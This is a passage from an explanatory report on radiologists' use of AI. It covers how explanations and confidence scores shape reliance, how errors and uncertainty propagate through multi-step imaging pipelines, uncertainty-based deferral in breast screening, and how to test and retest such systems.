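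Accuracy was low throughout partly because participants used their own devices, and 43% used a phone. They also saw all the images again before the AI gave its diagnosis, which could explain part of the final improvement.

### Written reasons

A language model can explain its answer in words, and a radiologist can compare those words with the image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats:

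| Format | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list of five, the table counts only the first diagnosis. The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

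Only the step-by-step format gave a statistically significant gain over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The comparison with the list supports this conclusion. However, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis and almost no explanation.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its answers 5 percentage points more accurate than when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists who received the step-by-step advice were 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the single diagnosis, so more accurate advice could account for most of the difference.

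Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether the advice and its explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still performed better. But it had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. This second test excluded cases where the format had changed the model's answer. The step-by-step group also had only four cases of wrong advice.

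The result for the list is discouraging because naming several possible diagnoses seems a natural way to express uncertainty. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists may stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful. Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy but had no significant effect on how useful they thought the advice was. Asking clinicians which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

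### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Language models may increase automation bias because fluent text can sound more certain than it should, an idea Sánchez describes as plausible but untested. A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, provides some evidence. Ten readers diagnosed chest images from 100 patients, first alone and then with advice from one of two language models. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the cases came from a teaching collection, and readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

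The researchers deliberately made one source of advice much better than the other. GPT-5 received image descriptions written by radiologists and was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. The researchers also rated the quality of the explanation that came with each answer.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct advice (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, GPT-5 or GPT-4o gave a well-argued but wrong diagnosis for a chest wall mass, and four of five readers accepted it. In another, three of five readers at first misdiagnosed a fungal lung infection, but all five got it right after reading an excellent explanation.

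Whether better reasons help overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose readers reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. With the study's odds ratios, better reasons would lower the first figure to about 25% and raise the second to about 42%. For 100 suggestions, the effect would be:

| Accuracy of the model | Fewer right suggestions rejected | More wrong suggestions accepted |
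|---|---|---|
| 76% | 4 | 3 |
| 27% | 1 | 9 |

The 30% starting rates are illustrative. A more persuasive explanation makes little net difference with the better model and does considerable harm with the weaker one.

Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis (0.80). In a 2026 skin disease study led by Xuhai Xu, explanations made non-experts more accurate, largely because the non-experts deferred to the AI. Explanations from language models were especially persuasive, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

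### What a confidence score can add

In the chest X-ray experiment, each suggestion came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. The score did not significantly affect physicians' confidence in their own diagnosis or how useful they found the advice. But when the advice was correct, the boxes worked better than comparison images for radiologists only if the score was low, and for other physicians only if it was high.

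Prinster and colleagues suggest that radiologists were sceptical of low-confidence comparison images, while the other physicians were easily convinced by high-confidence boxes. But when confidence was high, the boxes were also more precise and the comparison images were clearer examples of the disease, so the confidence percentage may not have caused the difference.

The experiment could not show whether a good confidence score helps physicians recognise errors. The researchers chose the percentages at random, so a wrong suggestion was as likely to be labelled 90% as a right one, and physicians lost nothing by ignoring the number.

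A useful score must be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong, which calibration alone does not ensure. Suppose two tools are each right in 80 of 100 cases. The first reports 80% confidence every time. The second reports 95% in 75 cases and 35% in the other 25. Both are well calibrated, but only the second helps a radiologist decide when to follow it. If the radiologist is right 70% of the time in both groups of cases, following the second tool at 95% and ignoring it at 35% gives the right answer in about 89 of 100 cases. With the first tool, the best simple policy is to always follow it, which gives the right answer in 80.

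Real confidence scores can be badly wrong. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, the AI reported 99.3% confidence that one patient's X-rays were normal when they showed an abnormality. Participants always saw the percentage together with the diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether the percentage made them rely on the AI more or less. Some scores are not meant as probabilities. Pesapane points out that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

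In the Seoul study, readers responded to advice appropriately more often when the model's confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82), though the link was weaker among expert readers. This is not strong evidence that confidence scores improve reliance, because the researchers randomly varied the model, not its confidence. If a model's confidence is usually higher when it is right, readers who simply agree with it will respond appropriately more often when its confidence is high.

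### When the last step is confident but its input is wrong

In a multi-step pipeline, a confidence score can be accurate for the last step but misleading about the final result. Suppose an upstream step reports whether a stroke patient's infarct core is small enough for thrombectomy, and it is right 80% of the time. The last step uses this result to suggest thrombectomy and reports 95% confidence. If that 95% assumes the upstream result is correct, the chance that both steps are right is only 76%.

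With three assumptions, the answer is 76%, because 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76:

1. When its input is right, the last step is right in 95% of the cases where it reports 95%.
2. It reports 95% equally often with right and wrong inputs.
3. A wrong input always leads to a wrong suggestion.

The radiologist sees an apparent 5% risk of error when the actual risk is 24%, which could change the decision. Suppose thrombectomy is right for half of such patients, and the radiologist is 80% sure that it is wrong for this one. If the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, an AI suggestion to perform thrombectomy should leave the radiologist 83% sure that it is right if the AI is right 95% of the time, but only 44% sure if the AI is right 76% of the time.

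The third assumption may be too pessimistic. If the last step still gives the right suggestion for 30% of wrong inputs, as in the earlier example of recovery, the chain is right 82% of the time (0.76 + 0.20 × 0.30).

The second assumption can fail in either direction. A last step that recognises strange inputs may report 95% less often when its input is wrong. But some wrong inputs look unusually clear, such as a reconstruction that has smoothed away a lesion, and the last step may then report 95% more often. The table shows what a reported 95% would mean in each case:

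| Right inputs that get a 95% score | Wrong inputs that get a 95% score | Final result right, no recovery | Final result right, 30% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 88% | 90% |
| Same share as wrong inputs | Same share as right inputs | 76% | 82% |
| 60% | 90% | 69% | 77% |

If the developers had calibrated the last step on the upstream step's actual outputs rather than on clean inputs, its confidence score would be 82% instead of 95%, assuming 30% recovery.

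Even that score could hide large differences between patients. Suppose half of them have sharp scans, which the upstream step gets right 95% of the time, and half have blurred scans, which it gets right 65% of the time. The upstream step's average accuracy is still 80%. With 30% recovery, the final suggestion is right for about 92% of patients with sharp scans and 72% of those with blurred ones. If the last step receives no information about the blur, it may report 82% for everyone. The chain has to pass on the upstream uncertainty to tell these patients apart, for example with the sampling methods described earlier.

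Explanations from the last step have the same limitation. A heat map cannot mark a lesion that the reconstruction removed, and a language model can write an excellent argument from a wrong description of a scan. The Seoul results suggest that such an argument would make radiologists more likely to accept the wrong answer, though the study did not test this.

The accuracy of a pipeline's last step can depend on its input. In *The Expertise Paradox*, a brain MRI study led by Severin Schramm at the Technical University of Munich, readers described the main finding on each scan. Three language models then each suggested three diagnoses based on the description and the patient's clinical details. The right diagnosis was among the three in 79–84% of cases when neuroradiologists described the scans, but in as few as 72% for one model when radiology residents did.

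AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that less experienced readers still gained the most from the suggestions. But the descriptions they gave the models were also the least accurate. A reader who overlooks a feature of the scan will leave it out of the description, and may then find the model's explanation convincing because it fits everything the reader noticed.

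## Returning uncertain cases to the radiologist and testing the whole chain

An AI system can defer uncertain cases to a radiologist. It estimates how uncertain its result is and issues the result only if the uncertainty is below a threshold.

Lowering the threshold for returning cases lets fewer errors through but gives radiologists more work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when an AI system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. But a system that returned every case would never be wrong and would save no work, so a hospital needs to know both what share of cases the system decides and how often it decides them correctly.

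### Deferral in breast cancer screening

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested what would have happened if AI had decided some cases alone. They set the thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations from 2003 to 2018 and tested them on the other half.

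For each examination, the AI gave a score for the probability of cancer and an estimate of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was too high, the case went to two radiologists. If not, the AI's score alone determined whether the woman was recalled for more tests.

The best of the eight uncertainty measures tested was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. On a scale from 0 to 1, entropy is 1 when that probability is 50%, 0.47 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 when it is 1% or 99%. The AI therefore counted as certain when the probability was either very high or very low.

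| | With deferral | Two radiologists for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 61.9% | 100% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The AI's AUC was 0.96 for the cases it classed as certain and 0.87 for the others, so the uncertainty measure identified cases in which the AI was less reliable. The measure also saved radiologists much more work than the AI's cancer score alone could. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that if only the examinations with the highest cancer scores had gone to radiologists, they would have had to read 91.1% of all examinations to get similar results.

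The AI missed some cancers even in cases it classified as certain. Its sensitivity in these cases was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. Deferral would have missed one early cancer that the screening programme had found, in a 52-year-old woman. One of her two radiologists had also rated the mammogram as normal.

A deferred case may be hard for radiologists too. Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations with uncertain AI results (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result.

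The study was retrospective and used one AI model, one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Radiologists might read differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases the AI had found uncertain. The study did not measure reading time, and 38% fewer examinations may save less than 38% of the time if the remaining ones are harder. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would probably differ in the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

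Verboom's team was planning a prospective study in August 2025 but does not seem to have published results yet. The closest prospective evidence is a Spanish study of 31,301 women, which Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI classed low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

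The Spanish system sorted cases by their risk of cancer, not by the AI's uncertainty, and left every recall to radiologists. The large Swedish trial described earlier also used risk scores, but to choose between one reader and two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI than without it (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). These studies support using AI to allocate radiologists' time, but they did not test deferral based on uncertainty.

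### Deferral at each step or at the end

The Dutch AI is itself a short chain that finds suspicious regions, classifies them and combines the results into one score. Verboom and colleagues estimated uncertainty only for the classification step, because they considered it the main source of error. If the detection step misses a tumour, the classifier never assesses it, and the examination can count as both normal and certain.

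Developers could instead let every step defer. Suppose a chain has three steps, and each would defer 10% of all patients. The share sent back to the radiologist would be 10% if the steps always defer the same patients, 30% if they never do, and 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) if the deferrals are independent. To keep the total at 10% with independent deferrals, each step could defer only about 3.5% of patients.

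A step that looks only at its own uncertainty may defer the wrong cases. Suppose perfusion software defers whenever the standard deviation of the core volume is above 8 mL. The alternative is to defer on joint uncertainty, which combines the uncertainty of all the steps, whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the final suggestion is wrong. If that suggestion depends only on whether the core is under 70 mL, and the errors are normally distributed, the two rules give:

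| Reported core | Standard deviation | Chance the true core is over 70 mL | Deferral at the step | Deferral on joint uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mL | 10 mL | Under 0.01% | Yes | No |
| 68 mL | 4 mL | 31% | No | Yes |
| 66 mL | 12 mL | 37% | Yes | Yes |

The step's own rule sends the case with a 30 mL core to the radiologist unnecessarily, and it passes on a doubtful suggestion for the patient with a 68 mL core without review.

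Small uncertainties can also add up. If each of three steps has a 6% chance of being wrong and defers to the radiologist only when that chance exceeds 10%, none of them defers. But if their errors are independent and no later step can correct an earlier mistake, the final result has a 17% chance of being wrong.

If each step can defer, a case can return to the radiologist earlier. When a quality check rejects a blurred scan, for example, the hospital may be able to repeat it while the patient is still on the scanner table. The radiologist also knows which step had the problem. Joint uncertainty is available only at the end, and only if every step passes on its uncertainty and the developers have calibrated the whole chain. A chain could use both methods, stopping early for unusable scans and checking the joint uncertainty before it issues a suggestion.

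Neither method catches confident errors. Suppose a chain is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, and for 30 of these its uncertainty is no higher than for the patients it gets right. If it defers 200 patients, including the other 70 errors, 30 of the remaining 800 results (3.8%) are wrong. Deferring another 200 patients would leave the error rate at about 3.8%, because it would remove right and wrong results in the same proportion.

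In a chain, such errors can start when the reconstruction step erases a lesion. Combining the steps' uncertainty estimates does not reveal the error, because none of them reflects the missing lesion.

### End-to-end tests on local cases

Finding confident errors requires comparing the chain's final output with evidence such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis. An end-to-end test does this by running the whole chain on real scans without correcting errors from earlier steps.

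Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, recommend that hospitals test AI on their own data, with the systems and workflow they use in practice. Their statement represents five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Local testing matters because AI can perform differently from one setting to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI alone, with an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

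A local test may need many cases. If an AI system finds 45 of 50 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. At the Dutch rate of roughly 9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a hospital would need more than 5,500 mammograms to include 50 cancers.

Hospitals also need to consider whether anyone would notice an error. Brady and colleagues recommend estimating how often each kind of error occurs, how likely staff are to notice and correct it, and how much harm it would do if uncorrected. Suppose a stroke chain wrongly flags 40 open arteries as blocked and gives 10 seriously wrong core volumes. If radiologists correct 95% of the false flags but only 20% of the wrong volumes, 2 false flags and 8 wrong volumes remain, which makes the rarer error the bigger problem.

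Tests that feed stored scans directly to the AI can miss failures in the connections between systems. In a 2023 study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI because an old coding error ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also reports that the AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations because they met its exclusion criteria.

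A trial run can also reveal differences between incoming images and earlier test data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where it did not affect patients' care. The incoming cases differed enough that the AI's threshold needed adjusting.

For language-model agents, Pan and colleagues recommend testing the whole sequence of actions, including what the agent does when a tool fails or an instruction is ambiguous. An agent can reach the right answer from an outdated document, but relying on that document may lead to a wrong answer for the next patient. They also recommend repeating the same task. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will succeed in five consecutive runs only 59% of the time.

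### Replacing one step's output

An end-to-end test shows how often the chain is wrong but not necessarily why. In *Imaging-101* (2026), language models wrote software for scientific imaging, including CT reconstruction. Some programs ran without error messages but used the wrong numerical conventions, and the final score alone did not reveal the cause. The researchers therefore also tested individual functions.

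In a replacement test, developers give the next step the correct output instead of the upstream step's own. The prostate MRI study described earlier did this with radiologists' outlines. For a stroke chain, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Correct result supplied for | Final suggestion right |
|---|---|
| No step | 80% |
| ASPECTS | 82% |
| Blocked vessel | 81% |
| Core volume | 90% |
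| All three | 95% |

The developers should work on the core volume first, because correcting it removes half of the errors. The remaining 5% come from the integration step. The three separate gains add up to 13 percentage points rather than 15 because some patients have more than one wrong result, and correcting only one of those results does not help.

The test can also show that upstream errors are not the main problem. *PCFBench* (2026) evaluates language models that design optical components in several steps. A chain using the older model GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 21.5% of tasks with its own upstream results and in 38.0% with correct ones. Upstream errors lowered the success rate, but the chain still failed at most tasks without them.

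The size of the effect may also depend on the model. In *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability* (2026), models wrote instructions for repairing faulty scientific images. They did worse when they used their own description of the fault instead of one written by a person, but the drop was smaller for stronger models.

A replacement test needs a correct output, which may not be available. For example, nobody knows the exact core volume at the time of the scan, although a later scan can approximate it. A step trained on imperfect inputs may also perform worse with perfect ones, which would make upstream errors look less harmful than they are.

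Developers can also test a step by giving it worse input. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) compares a classifier's results on original mammogram regions with its results on AI reconstructions of them. Very faithful reconstructions preserved the classifier's decisions, but its performance collapsed with the least faithful ones. The study used preselected regions, so it did not include errors in finding them.

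### Injecting known errors

Developers can deliberately introduce an error at one step to see whether it changes the final suggestion. For example, they could add 10 mL to the measured core volume of each of 200 past stroke patients and count how many final suggestions change. If the integration step applied only the 70 mL limit, suggestions would change only for patients whose measured core was between 60 and 70 mL. An integration step that also used the plain CT might sometimes reject the false volume.

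This test measures the recovery rate, *r*, in the formula for chains given earlier. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) concludes that recovery depends on whether later steps can reconstruct the lost information. For example, a later step could rescore the scan if it received the scan along with the ASPECTS, but not if it received only the ASPECTS.

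Tests of language models need a control, because a model's answers can change for reasons other than the error being tested. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes planting false facts in the stored records that an AI assistant uses to answer questions. In a separate control run, the researchers only reordered the sentences in the same records. The false facts appeared to cause 267 wrong answers. Restoring the true fact corrected 209 of them, but 55 of the 267 were chance changes or also occurred in the control run. Without these checks, the researchers would have wrongly attributed about a fifth of the 267 to the false facts.

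*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) found that errors near the end of a medical agent's reasoning lowered its quality more than errors near the start. This may be because fewer steps remain to correct them. But the study rated the quality of the reasoning, not whether the final diagnosis was right.

Pan and colleagues describe a mathematical model of how errors spread, which other researchers developed by injecting errors into a simulated self-driving car:

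λ_m(t) = λ_m⁰(t) + Σ λ_m,n(t)

Here λ_m(t) is the rate of errors in component *m* at time *t*. The first term on the right is the rate at which the component makes errors of its own, and the sum adds the errors triggered by earlier mistakes in other components. This model fitted the simulation better than models that treated the components as independent. Developers would need long-term records of errors and handovers to estimate such rates for AI agents in everyday use, and Pan and colleagues say these records are still missing.

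Developers can also test deferral by injecting errors. If they add motion blur to old scans and the chain makes more mistakes without deferring more cases, its uncertainty estimate gives little protection against blur.

### Retesting after an update

Test results apply only to the version of the chain that was tested. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. In a chain, that can include every later step.

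The change may be in the imaging equipment rather than the AI. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* identifies a software update on a mammography machine that caused a large increase in recalls in an earlier AI study. A hospital that retested only after AI updates would have missed the cause. In the audit, one medical physics department had between two and six software versions in use at any one time on 26 machines from the same manufacturer.

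Brady and colleagues recommend repeating local tests whenever the AI software or related equipment changes. They cite a breast screening product whose recall rate changed substantially after what they describe as an AI update. This may be the same incident. The hospital had to adjust the threshold before the product was accurate enough to keep using.

One update can change several steps. After a mammography product fell short in tests, its developer expanded the training data, changed how the software prepared images and added an image-quality check, according to *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*. Even if each change is an improvement, later steps may depend on how the old version behaved.

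A hospital can test an update simply by running the old and new versions on the same past cases. Suppose that among 500 patients, the new version corrects 15 wrong suggestions but makes 15 errors that the old version didn't. Accuracy is unchanged, but 30 patients would receive different advice. A radiologist should look at those cases before the hospital installs the update.

Performance can also change without an update, for example because the hospital starts treating different patients. Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating AI tools at least once a year. Between these tests, hospitals can track how often the AI agrees with radiologists' reports and how many scans it fails to process.

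Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If a radiologist follows a wrong suggestion, the report matches the AI's output and the error counts as a success. Brady and colleagues also point out that this comparison may not work for measurements that people cannot easily reproduce, such as the core volume in a stroke chain.

### What CURE-AI would tell clinicians

A deferred case is easier to handle if the radiologist knows why the system was uncertain. Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, propose linking each source of uncertainty to a specific response:

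| Source of uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|
| Missing data | Ask for a particular test or record |
| Natural variation, with complete data | Advise against more tests and continue with standard care |
| Too much uncertainty for the risk involved | Leave the decision to the clinician |
| Conflict with a hospital protocol | Withhold the AI's advice, or alert a supervisor if the risk is high |
| Too few measurements over time | Recommend another assessment later |

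In one example, a 65-year-old with diabetes arrives at hospital confused. The AI rates high blood sugar as likely, but a blood test and the latest readings from the patient's glucose monitor are missing. The system requests both before recommending treatment.

Clinicians could also ask which component caused the uncertainty and whether new evidence would reduce it. A radiologist using a stroke pipeline might learn that the core volume was doubtful because the patient had moved. To make this possible, each step would have to pass on information such as its margin of error and a list of missing data.

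The rule for deferral takes the possible harm into account:

defer if U × R > τ

Here *U* is the total uncertainty, *R* is the risk of the decision and *τ* is a safety threshold that each hospital sets. Suppose *U* is 0.2 and *τ* is 0.5. The system would proceed with a minor decision with a risk of 1, because *U* × *R* is 0.2. It would defer a decision about surgery with a risk of 5, because *U* × *R* is 1.

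Nobody has yet tested CURE-AI with clinicians or real patient data. Zikos and colleagues illustrate it with a single hypothetical patient. They propose a simulation with past patient records and then a study with clinicians. They say the system's central idea would need revision if it did not reduce unnecessary tests or breaches of protocol.

The framework would also need changes for radiology. It treats high aleatoric uncertainty as natural variation if no data are missing and the model's reasons are stable. A blurred scan could meet these conditions. The system would then advise against more tests, even though repeating the scan might solve the problem. Developers could avoid this by counting a poor-quality scan as missing data.

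Calculating *U* for a chain is also difficult. Zikos and colleagues represent the pipeline's uncertainty as the sum of each step's variance, given the output of the step before. This sum leaves out how a step can amplify earlier errors. For example, a step that doubles its input also doubles any error in that input, which quadruples the error's variance. They present the formula as a concept, not a method of calculation, so a working system would need something else, such as the sampling methods described earlier.

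The deferral rule cannot catch confident errors either. If *U* is 0.01 for a wrong result, the product is 0.05 even with a risk of 5. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system would issue the result.
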